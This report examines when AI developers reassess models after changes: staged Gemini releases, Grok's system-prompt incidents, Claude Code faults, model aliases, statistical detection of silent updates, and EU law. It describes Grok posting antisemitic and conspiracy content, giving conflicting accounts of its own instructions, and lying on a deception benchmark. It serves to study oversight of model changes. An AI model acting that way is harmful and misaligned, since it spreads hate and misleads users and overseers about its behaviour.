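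On 28 October, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented Carbon as Google's strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities. Google at first gave it only to selected cyber defenders, through a scheme called Fairwind. TrustList's software directory entry, also titled *Gemini 4 Carbon*, adds that Google was taking part in the US government's voluntary testing of models before release. *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Google opened Carbon on 10 November to developers, businesses and subscribers to its most expensive consumer plans.

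Unlike the "experimental" label of 2025, this limited release restricted who could use Carbon for nearly two weeks, so Google had time to test the model and publish the results before the public release. In early November, however, the latest entries in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a dated index, ran up to 5 November and included no card for Carbon. Google may have tested Carbon without publishing a card, and it may skip the full assessment for some limited releases. But it could not easily have relied on Argon's results for the wider release, because Carbon's main strength was cybersecurity, the area in which Google's models had been past the alert threshold since March 2025.

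Neon appeared on 18 November, eight days after Carbon's wider release. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented it as a cheaper model for complex coding and analysis. Relying on an earlier assessment would be easier to defend for Neon, provided that Google's screening showed it to be no more capable than Carbon or Argon in the relevant areas. It is not clear whether Google published a separate assessment of either Carbon or Neon.

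### What has become clearer since 2025

Google has improved most on timing. It took three weeks to publish safety results after its March 2025 release, but published them on release day for Gemini 3 Pro. This is still not the set timetable for safety evaluations that the lawmakers wanted. Google has also stopped covering successive models in one card under a changing name, at least for versions with their own numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro had its own card and its own frontier results, whereas the May 2025 version of 2.5 Pro only had a column in its predecessor's card.

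Outside testing is also more visible, but a section on external tests need not include the names and dates the lawmakers asked for. Their request for a definition of deployment matters more now because Google has begun to release its strongest models in stages, and the public cannot tell at which stage a published assessment is due.

Google explained its testing decisions more clearly in May 2025 than it did for 3.1 Pro. In a note under each risk area, it stated which frontier tests it had not repeated on the new version and why, so readers could see the reasoning and disagree with it. Google justified the full evaluation of 3.1 Pro with little more than a reference to its framework. An explanation is even more useful when Google decides against new tests, because its current framework allows it to do that without telling anyone.

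## Does changing only the system prompt call for a new assessment?

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI do not list system prompt edits among the changes that trigger a reassessment. Google, for example, screens new versions of Gemini after post-training, and editing a prompt involves no training. But developers run some safety tests with the system prompt in place, and some use the prompt itself as a safeguard. An edit can therefore undermine part of an earlier assessment, even if the weights stay the same.

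### How a few lines change a model's answers

A language model generates each word of its answer from all the preceding text, which includes the system prompt in every conversation. Developers also train models to give the system prompt high priority. A new line in it therefore affects all users at once, including in conversations its author never considered. In 404 Media's *Why did Grok start talking about white genocide*, Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech said that models can respond unpredictably to hidden instructions, especially when these conflict with other instructions.

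The New York Times tested this effect on Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions, using system prompts that xAI had written at different times. With the May 2025 prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent in the United States since 2016. With the early July prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

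By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) notes that they had moved to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion. Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke", so the shifts to the left were probably not what xAI wanted. The test recreated older versions of Grok instead of observing them, but it shows that a developer cannot easily predict a prompt's effects from its wording.

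Editing a prompt is quick and cheap, which helps explain why a prompt change usually gets less scrutiny than a new model. Developers plan evaluations and user trials around a training run. xAI put prompt changes through code review, in which a colleague normally reads a change to a program before it goes live. Code review is good at finding a broken command, but a reviewer who reads only the new text does not see how the model responds to it.

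### The unauthorised edit of May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with comments about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that a South African court has rejected. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists questions about HBO's name changes, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, got a similar reply when she posted a photo from a dog show and asked, "is this true?" She told the Associated Press (in Newsday, 2025) that someone had clearly hard-coded the answer. Chatbots' answers normally vary, but Grok's made nearly identical points.

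xAI confirmed late the next day that someone had changed the @grok prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. Its statement, quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*, described an instruction to give "a specific response on a political topic", which broke the company's policies. The replies stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, and someone deleted many of them. xAI reversed the edit but did not publish its wording or name the person responsible.

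Grok's answers about its own behavior conflicted, so they were no substitute for an explanation. It told some users that its creators had instructed it to accept the claim, but answered no when CNBC asked whether xAI had programmed it to promote the claim.

xAI had a review process for prompts, but in the company's words it "was circumvented in this incident" (Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025)). It had happened before. In February, an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone, and Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A rule that required a new assessment for every prompt edit would not have stopped either person unless xAI had also made it technically impossible to skip the review.

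### The old instructions of July 2025

The July incident began with a deliberate change to Grok's prompt. On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". The new prompt told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. By 8 July, users were accusing it of a rightward tilt (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*).

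At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI also updated some of the software that feeds into @grok. The update accidentally restored instructions that the company had stopped using. Over the following hours Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without provocation. The episode lasted 16 hours, according to xAI's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The company then froze the public account, though people could still talk to Grok privately.

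xAI found the cause through *ablations*, tests in which it removed parts of the instructions to see what each part did. It blamed three lines. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. The others told it to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. In a thread full of hate speech, Grok followed these lines by joining in.

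The same instruction about tone can be safe in one product and dangerous in another. GPT-4o's older prompt had a line about matching the user's "vibe", similar to the instruction in @grok's prompt, and OpenAI concluded that it had not caused the model's sycophancy in April 2025. But ChatGPT mostly talks to one person in private, while @grok was replying to strangers' public arguments.

The prompt was probably not the whole cause either. Simon Willison first guessed that the published lines about the media and political incorrectness were to blame, then added an objection from Ian Bicking, who thought it credulous to blame a prompt update when other models could not be pushed into Nazism this way (Willison). Musk partly agreed. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quotes him as writing that he had spent several hours trying to solve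 the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". If so, the old instructions brought out something already in the weights, and a safety test of those weights with a milder prompt could have missed it.

xAI apologised on the night of 11 July and reactivated the account the next day, having removed the old code and restructured the system. It kept editing. New instructions on 11 July told Grok not to trust secondary sources such as the mainstream media blindly, and on 15 July xAI brought back an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers, according to The Decoder.

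Around the same time, xAI used prompt edits to fix two faults in its new model, Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web and sometimes found the MechaHitler meme. When they asked what it thought, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said. A new line in the published prompt required answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" (Willison, 2025).

### What became of xAI's promises

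After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

xAI began publishing the prompts immediately, and its GitHub page still listed them that October. But the public record was incomplete. The line about offending politically correct people, which xAI blamed for the July incident, does not appear in the history of the prompts it had published. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noticed the gap and argued that xAI should publish prompts automatically whenever it deploys them, because its manual process was clearly inadequate. Even so, he could only find the omission because xAI had published the other prompts and quoted the missing line in its apology.

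It is less clear what happened to the promised checks. The July fault came from a software update, and xAI did not call it unauthorised. The old instructions could reach the model without anyone editing the published prompt, so a check on prompt edits alone could easily have missed them. A useful review would have to examine all the instructions the model receives, including any that other software adds.

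The monitoring worked slowly at best. xAI noticed the July replies on the morning of the 8th, but the account stayed active until about 3 p.m., so xAI took at least three hours to act. It has not said whether the round-the-clock team was in place by then. In March 2026 X was again investigating racist and offensive posts by Grok, according to OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). Those posts were responses to users' prompts, and there is no evidence that a change to the system prompt caused them.

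### Faults in Claude's instructions, settings and servers

xAI's promises were mostly about who could edit a prompt and who could read it. Anthropic's experience in 2026 raised the harder question of how to find out what an edit does.

In April 2026, Anthropic briefly gave Claude Code a word limit because a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to be wordy. The limit was 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested the prompt for several weeks, found no decline on the evaluations it ran, and released it with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. It found a decline only after users complained about quality, when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations.

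This prompt had been tested well beyond a code review, so the problem was the choice of tests. Anthropic wrote the instruction because of Opus 4.7's wordiness, but it also affected two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. One prompt edit can therefore be a separate change for each model that receives it.

The other two faults that spring, the lower default for thinking effort and the bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning, did not involve the prompt. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that users complained about all three faults for six weeks, although the weights had not changed. Anthropic's own staff had trouble reproducing the bug because two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only inside the company, hid it.

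In response, Anthropic said it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, keep testing the effect of individual lines, and apply instructions written for one model only to that model. Changes that might make Claude less intelligent would also go through a waiting period and a gradual rollout, and more employees would use the public version of Claude Code. The commitment to test every prompt change covers only Claude Code, and Anthropic did not say that the evaluations would include safety tests.

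A developer can also degrade a model's answers without changing its instructions or settings. Between early August and early September 2025, three faults in the infrastructure that runs Claude made some of its answers worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the system sent some requests to the wrong servers, produced odd characters or broken code, and chose lower-quality responses too often. One fault affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 for almost a month. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, records that others affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and, for 56.5 hours, Opus 4 and 4.1.

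These problems first looked like normal variation in performance, and Anthropic admitted that it took too long to notice them internally. It said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that Anthropic was changing its internal processes. A rule based on intended changes would not have helped, because Anthropic had not meant to change the model's behaviour. Only continued testing of the live service could have caught the faults before users did.

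### Which test results depend on the prompt

xAI is the clearest example of a developer that relied on its prompt for safety. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out. There was therefore no published baseline for Grok 4 when xAI edited its prompt that month. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which followed on 20 August, the company described instructions in the system prompt as its "primary safeguard" against tendencies such as deception. It also put its policy on refusing dangerous requests in the prompt, and found that this greatly reduced harmful answers.

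xAI tested the model's honesty and political bias with those instructions in place. It removed the safeguards to test for dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge of virology, because it wanted to measure what the model could do without them. Rewriting the prompt would therefore leave the capability results largely valid. The results on honesty, bias and refusals would apply only as long as the new prompt had the same effect as the old one.

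In its safety framework of the same date, xAI (2025) required a model to lie on less than half of the questions in MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Grok 4 lied on 43% of them with the honesty instruction. xAI wrote that its prompt "sharply reduces" deception but did not publish the rate without it. If the instruction lowered the rate by seven percentage points or more, deleting that one line would have made Grok 4 fail xAI's own standard.

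xAI later moved more of its safeguards into training. For Grok 4.1, it trained the model to be honest and less sycophantic, and tested it "with our production system prompt", meaning the prompt that users would get. The scores in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) were worse than Grok 4's.

| Model | Main safeguard described | Dishonesty on MASK | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Instructions in the system prompt | 0.43 | 0.07 |
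| Grok 4.1, answering directly | Training | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Grok 4.1, reasoning first | Training | 0.49 | 0.19 |

Lower scores are better. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show that training works less well than a prompt. But trained behavior should be harder to remove by accident, because an employee cannot delete it from a text file. By April 2026, xAI was training models to reason about its refusal policy before answering, according to its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). It also adds a fixed reminder of its safety policy to the system prompt for some models it sells to other companies.

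xAI's current framework, from June 2026, requires a full risk assessment at least once a year. xAI (2026) says it "may" also run smaller evaluations when it releases an updated model, after a serious incident, when new uses of a model materially increase risk, or when it has reason to believe that the basis for accepting the risks has materially changed. The framework lists system prompts as a safeguard but does not mention edits to them. Deleting the refusal policy would arguably meet the last condition, but someone at xAI would first have to recognise that the edit mattered, and the evaluation would still be optional.

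The other frameworks are similarly open to interpretation. OpenAI's rule about changes in deployment conditions and Anthropic's rule about notable changes to safeguards could each cover the removal of an important instruction. An edit that only made a chatbot ruder would not normally fall under either rule.

Outsiders can rarely check whether the prompt used in a test is the one users now get. In July 2025, Anthropic and xAI were the only major developers that published their chatbots' prompts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025). OpenAI and Google published none for their frontier systems. Meta and DeepSeek did not disclose the prompts for their own services, though anyone who runs their downloadable models can write a different one.

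### Should developers treat prompts like weights?

The argument for treating prompt changes like weight changes is that both can have the same effects. Users of @grok had no reason to care whether antisemitic replies came from new training or from old instructions. If anything, prompts need closer control than weights, because one person can change the behaviour of a widely used chatbot in minutes, without much computing power. A company that counts its prompt as a safeguard when it accepts a model's risks should apply the same standard of evidence when it changes that prompt.

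The main objection to requiring a full assessment before a prompt edit is that such edits are often the fastest way to stop harm, as with OpenAI's patch to the sycophantic GPT-4o. If OpenAI had needed to complete an assessment first, hundreds of millions of people would have kept using the worse version until it was done. A slow approval process could also lead developers to leave small faults unfixed.

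This is a good argument against delaying every edit, but a weaker one against testing. A developer can often restore a prompt it has already tested, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its word limits, and this needs no new assessment. Writing new instructions in a hurry is riskier, because a new sentence can affect thousands of other conversations in ways the developer has had little time to test. xAI's repairs in July 2025 changed Grok's political instructions twice in five days. xAI could also switch off the public account while it looked for the cause, but shutting down a service as widely used as ChatGPT would be much more drastic.

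Another objection to reassessing after every prompt change is cost, since developers make many minor edits, such as OpenAI's change to how GPT-4o called its image generator. Repeating weapons tests after each edit would achieve little, particularly if the developer ran the original tests without the system prompt. Automated tests of refusals, honesty and sycophancy are much cheaper and measure the behaviour that a prompt is most likely to change.

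A sensible rule would therefore be to repeat the tests whose results depended on the old prompt, before an ordinary edit and immediately after an emergency one. For @grok, the tests would have to include hostile public threads as well as single questions, since the July instructions did the most damage when Grok copied other posters in a thread. Anthropic's word limits passed several weeks of testing and still made Claude Code worse, so even a careful developer would have reason to try a new prompt on a small share of users first.

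## What happens when a model name starts pointing to a different model?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all publish rules about which model names are aliases that can move to a new snapshot, but Google has also redirected names that looked fixed.

### Which names move, and with how much notice

| Developer | Names that can move | Minimum notice before retiring a model | Requests for a retired model |
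|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Many undated names, and chat-latest | Six months for most models, three for specialised variants, as little as two weeks for previews | Fail |
| Google | Names ending in "latest", and some retired preview and stable names | Two weeks for previews | Sometimes go to a newer model |
| Anthropic | Undated names of models older than Claude 4.6 | 60 days | Fail |

At OpenAI, a model name with a date normally identifies one snapshot, while the same name without the date points to whichever snapshot the company chooses. According to its changelog, OpenAI switched the name gpt-realtime-mini, a voice model, from an October snapshot to a December one on 13 January 2026. Customers could keep using the October version by requesting it under its dated name. OpenAI had released the December snapshot four weeks earlier, so customers had time to test it, but the release entry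 did not give a date for the switch.

The name chat-latest has no dated versions that developers can use instead. The only snapshot listed on its model page, OpenAI's *Chat Latest*, is the alias itself. OpenAI warns there that it will update the underlying snapshot regularly, and recommends a different model for commercial products. The changelog has six entries for the name in 2026.

| Date | Event | What chat-latest meant |
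|---|---|---|
| 5 May | Introduced | Latest Instant model in ChatGPT |
| 28 May | New snapshot | Latest Instant model in ChatGPT |
| 24 June | New snapshot | Latest Instant model in ChatGPT |
| 6 August | New snapshot | Latest model for Plus and Pro subscribers |
| 7 October | New snapshot | Latest model for Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users |
| 24 November | New snapshot | Latest model for Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users |

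OpenAI pointed chat-latest to a different model five times in less than seven months, 23 to 62 days apart. In August, it also changed the name's meaning from ChatGPT's fast Instant line to the newest model for certain paying users. None of the entries identifies the new snapshot by date or number. A researcher who tested chat-latest in June can record the test date but cannot request the same model again.

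Google sorts its model names into four classes: stable, preview, latest and experimental. It replaces the model behind a "latest" name with every new release of that type of model. According to its changelog, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026 and pointed gemini-flash-latest to it the same day, so most developers using that name could not have tested the model first.

Google has also narrowed its promise to warn developers before changing the model behind a "latest" name. In July 2026, it still promised to email them two weeks ahead, but by October it promised this only "for breaking changes". Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log kept by an outside site, dates the new wording to 20 July and calls it a clarification. Breaking changes are normally those that stop existing programs from working. A new model can be much more flattering, or much more willing to answer dangerous questions,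 without doing that.

Google can redirect requests for a stable model name to a different model. It writes that stable models "usually don't change" and advises most developers to use them in finished products. It released gemini-3.7-flash as a stable model on 13 August 2026. Eight weeks later, on 8 October, it deprecated the model and began sending requests for it to gemini-3.8-flash. On the same day, it began sending requests for gemini-3.5-flash to gemini-3.6-flash. Google says that on its cloud platform for businesses, requests for a retired model typically return an error.

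Anthropic has the strictest rule. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, each undated name, such as claude-sonnet-4-6, has identified a single snapshot, and Anthropic releases any updated version under a new name. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* describes the belief that these names always lead to the newest version as a common misconception. Older undated names, such as claude-opus-4-5, are aliases that can move between snapshots, and in 2025 Anthropic typically moved them within a week of releasing a new one. By December 2026 only two models with such aliases remained in service, and Anthropic's status table lists just one snapshot for each, so in practice the aliases had no other snapshot to move to.

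When Anthropic retires a model, requests for it return an error, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Customers who missed the notice find out immediately because their programs stop working. By contrast, if Google redirects a customer's requests to another model, the customer may not notice for months.

Old snapshots usually remain available for a year or more. Claude Opus 4.1 was available for exactly a year, and the first GPT-5 snapshot is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, after 16 months. Developers sometimes give less notice than their policies suggest. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline, but its schedule allows three months for the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, and gives no reason. Developers can also close a snapshot to new users while keeping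 it in service. Since September 2026, Google has limited the Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before, so a researcher who has never tested them can no longer start.

### Changes behind a fixed name

Answers can change even when a model name keeps pointing to the same model. Anthropic keeps the weights fixed for each name, but it changes the request router, the safety classifiers and the software that selects each word. It warns that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour and are the most likely explanation when a previously stable model starts to behave differently.

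OpenAI's image fault of September 2026 was probably more than minor. An image-encoding error had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding pictures. OpenAI fixed it on 25 September, three days after releasing the models, and recommended that customers who used images rerun their evaluations. The error affected any tests of the models' image skills during those three days. When OpenAI fixed a smaller image bug in GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it told customers that they did not need to do anything.

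### The Gemini preview that kept its date

On 4 April 2025 Google released gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, a paid preview of the Gemini 2.5 Pro version it had launched on 25 March. The date in the name suggested a fixed snapshot, but when Google released its next preview on 6 May, it wrote in the changelog that the March name would "automatically point to the new version". On 26 June it redirected the name again, to the final version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

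The name therefore pointed to the March model for 32 days, the May model for the next 51 days, and the final model after that. Google planned to retire the name on 2 December. If it did so on that date, the name pointed to the March model, whose date it carried, for only about 13% of the time it existed.

Google warned developers in March 2025 that it could swap one experimental model for another without prior notice, according to an early version of its documentation. But the name it redirected in May belonged to a paid preview, which developers could reasonably expect to be more stable than an experiment. The changelog didn't mention the redirection before the day it happened. Google gave more notice for the May preview, announcing on 5 June that it would redirect that name three weeks later.

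People who used the Gemini app got even less information. When Google updated 2.5 Pro in May, the app did not indicate the change (9to5Google, 2025).

The redirection mattered because the May version was slightly worse than the March version at science and mathematics. A developer who had chosen the March version for those subjects would have gotten slightly worse results after the change, even if they had followed the standard advice to request a dated version.

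Google did much the same in 2026. On 26 February it announced that it would shut down gemini-3-pro-preview, and on 9 March it pointed the name to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers had 11 days' notice, three fewer than Google now promises for previews. Google had at least run a full frontier evaluation on 3.1 Pro, so the change did not move developers to an unassessed model, but the published results for 3 Pro no longer described the model behind the name.

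### When ChatGPT answers with another model

In autumn 2025, OpenAI began answering some messages within ChatGPT conversations with a different model from the one the user had chosen. It had announced the plan on 2 September in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). According to a passage quoted by Reece (2025), OpenAI would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected".

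By late September, users who had chosen GPT-4o were complaining that a different model was answering them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety routing system. He said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that the system switched models temporarily, one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked". OpenAI's release notes for 3 October also confirm the routing.

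The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI's September announcement presented the routing as a safeguard for moments of acute distress, whereas Turley later described it as covering sensitive and emotional topics in general. Users also identified gpt-5-chat-safety as one of the models answering them.

OpenAI had good reasons for switching models, given GPT-4o's record with people in a mental health crisis, and it had announced the policy in advance. But each switch was at first hard to notice, because few people think to ask a chatbot which model is replying. OpenAI later said that some replies would carry a note reading "Used GPT-5", according to a user who quoted it in the forum thread *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*.

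The routing could mislead anyone testing the chatbot from outside. If a researcher that October had chosen GPT-4o in ChatGPT and sent it 100 messages from an imaginary person in distress, the router would have sent many of them to GPT-5 because they were about distress. After scoring the replies, the researcher could easily have concluded that GPT-4o had become safer. Ordinary questions would still have gone to GPT-4o, so checking a few of them would not have exposed the mistake.

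### What becomes of an outside test result

A test result describes the snapshot that was tested. Once an alias moves to a new snapshot, the result no longer describes what users of the alias get, although it may still be a good estimate if the two snapshots are similar. A benchmark score from 6 May 2026 for chat-latest was out of date by 28 May.

This affects companies that build products on a model as much as it affects researchers. If a firm tests a medical chatbot for dangerous advice and then runs it on an alias, it has tested only the version that the alias pointed to at the time. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all recommend fixed versions for finished products. But providers eventually retire fixed versions, and the firm then has to test the replacement within the notice period.

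The developer's position is different because safety frameworks apply to models and how companies deploy them, and a model does not become more capable when an old name starts pointing to it. If the developer has already assessed Gemini 3.8 Flash, sending it Gemini 3.7 Flash's traffic gives little reason to repeat tests of whether it could help with weapons or cyberattacks. The case for skipping those tests is weaker for a name like chat-latest, because OpenAI often points it to a new snapshot and publishes only a short description of that snapshot.

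Retiring old models makes it harder to measure how models change over time. If a researcher suspects that a new version is more sycophantic than an old one, the cleanest check is to ask both the same questions and score the answers the same way, which is impossible once the old version is unavailable. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models for ongoing and comparative studies. It has promised to preserve the weights and hopes to make old models publicly available again eventually.

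### Comparing answers from two dates

Outsiders who suspect a silent update can repeat an old test and compare the scores. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. But a score on one task can stay the same while the model changes in other ways.

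A more general approach is to compare the answers themselves. The tester checks whether answers from two dates differ by more than answers from a single day normally do. Statisticians call this a two-sample test.

One version of the test uses a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy, which is large when answers resemble others from the same date more than they resemble answers from the other date. The tester first chooses a measure of similarity between two answers, then calculates

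D = A + B − 2C

Here A is the average similarity between pairs of answers from the first date, B is the same average for the second date, and C is the average similarity between an answer from one date and an answer from the other. D estimates the squared discrepancy. If nothing has changed, A, B and C should be about equal, and D should be close to zero.

Suppose a tester asks a model to name a colour in ten separate conversations on 1 March and ten more on 1 April, with identical wording and settings. The answers below are invented for this example.

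| Date | "Blue" | "Green" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 8 | 2 |
| 1 April | 2 | 8 |

The tester gives two answers a similarity of 1 if they are the same word and 0 if they are not.

1. Ten answers form 45 pairs. In March, 28 of these pairs are both "blue" and one is both "green", so A is 29/45, or 0.644. By the same reasoning, B is also 0.644.
2. There are 100 ways to pair a March answer with an April answer. In 16 pairs both answers are "blue" and in 16 both are "green", so C is 0.32.
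3. D is therefore 0.644 + 0.644 − 0.64, or about 0.65.

The tester still needs to know how often chance alone would produce a value this large. If the model had not changed, the dates would not matter, and any division of the 20 answers into two groups of ten would be equally likely. There are 184,756 such divisions, and 4,252 of them, or about 2.3%, give a D at least as large as the real one. A tester who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would conclude that the model, or something around it, had changed.

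With more questions or longer answers, there are too many divisions to try every one, so a computer tries perhaps a thousand at random. Exact matches also become rare when answers are long, so the tester can use a looser measure of similarity, such as the share of positions at which two answers have the same word.

The test easily misses small changes. If the model had answered "blue" six times in April instead of twice, about 63% of the divisions would have produced a D at least as large, and the tester would have no evidence of a change. The test also raises false alarms. Someone who ran it every day with a 5% threshold would get about 18 a year from a model that never changed. Lowering the threshold to 0.1% would cut this to about one every three years, but ten answers per date would then be too few to detect even the change from eight blues to two.

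Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed this approach in *Model Equality Testing*. They studied companies that sell access to Meta's Llama models. Such a company might compress a model to save money, or retrain it, without telling its customers. Because anyone can download Llama's weights, the researchers could generate reference answers from Meta's original version and compare them with each company's answers.

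With an average of ten samples per prompt, their test detected a typical deliberate alteration about three times in four (median power 77.4%). In summer 2024, they tested 31 commercial services offering four Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test would be expected to flag only one or two of 31 faithful services, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the 11.

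Nobody outside OpenAI, Google or Anthropic has the original weights of GPT-6 or Claude to use as a reference, so a tester has to start saving answers before there is any reason to suspect a change. It also helps to question a dated snapshot at the same times as the alias. If only the alias's answers change, the developer has probably moved the alias to a different model. If both change, the cause may be the servers or filters they share.

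### Tests on output probabilities

Counting answers discards information about the probabilities behind them. A model calculates a probability for every possible word or part of a word before choosing one. Some services report the logarithms of these probabilities, known as *log probabilities*, which let a tester see a small shift directly.

Suppose an update lowers the probability of "blue" from 62% to 55%. A tester who only counts answers would need roughly 800 from each date to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. With log probabilities, the tester would see the value fall from −0.48 to −0.60. The values vary slightly between identical requests because of how the servers do the calculations, so the tester averages several requests from each date and compares the averages with a two-sample test.

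In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin and colleagues detected changes to a model as small as a single step of further training, while requesting only one token of output at a time. They estimated that their method costs about a thousandth as much as existing ones, which would make it affordable to check many services regularly.

But the newest models increasingly lack the features such tests need. Customers using GPT-6 Astra cannot get log probabilities or set the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's choices are. At a very low temperature, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so a tester needs fewer samples to notice a change. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026, and Google deprecated its own in July. Testers of these models have to compare ordinary, variable answers, which takes more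 samples and misses more changes.

### What a detected change means

A positive result shows that the answers have changed, but not why. The developer may have installed new weights, edited a system prompt, tightened a filter, fixed a bug like the one in GPT-6 Sol's image encoding, or moved the model to different hardware. Most of the differences Gao and colleagues looked for could come from attempts to save money.

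A detected change does not mean that the model has become more dangerous. OpenAI's routing of sensitive messages, for example, would have clearly changed replies to people in distress, but it was meant to make those replies safer. The size of a statistical signal also doesn't show how large the risk is. With enough samples, a tester can detect a trivial change of wording with near certainty, while an update that makes a model slightly more willing to help with a weapon may barely affect its answers to everyday questions.

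A test that finds no change can also mislead. Retraining usually shifts a model's probabilities a little on almost every question, so a sensitive test can detect new weights with nearly any prompt. But a filter or router affects only the messages that trigger it. Someone who asked GPT-4o to name a colour every day in autumn 2025 would have found nothing unusual, no matter how often ChatGPT was sending other people's conversations to GPT-5.

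When one of these tests detects a change, outsiders can rerun the evaluations that matter to them, such as those for sycophancy or refusals, to measure whether the new version is better or worse.

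## What does the law require when a released model is changed?

Few laws deal with updates to AI models, and those that do mostly let the developer decide whether a change is large enough to matter. The most detailed rules are in a voluntary European Union code that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a "substantially modified" version of a very large model. New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. Neither state defines "substantially modified".

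### Updating a Model Report in the EU

The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) covers *systemic risks*, the large-scale harms that come with the capabilities of the most advanced models. Developers that sign the Code must always examine four of these risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks that their model might pose.

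Before releasing such a model in the EU, a developer must carry out a full risk assessment and complete a Model Report. It gives this report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on these models. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. For example, a developer might write that its justification depends on the model being unable to plan laboratory work without an expert's help.

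Measure 7.6 of the Code covers what happens after release. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification. Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions listed in the report has come about.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, or will do so.
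- People use the model, or companies build it into products, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments, such as a much better testing method, suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate.

Further post-training, new affordances such as additional tools, and more computing power for each answer could all meet the second condition.

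This list is wider than the triggers in the companies' own frameworks. Google's current framework has a similar test of whether a change undermines the case for accepting the risks, but the test covers only gains in capability. The Code would also require a developer to check this if it gave an old model laboratory software, or if retraining made the model more likely to deceive its overseers.

If the developer deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update to the report, it must finish both the update and a new full assessment before releasing the change. If the grounds for an update arise in some other way, such as through an incident, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of them.

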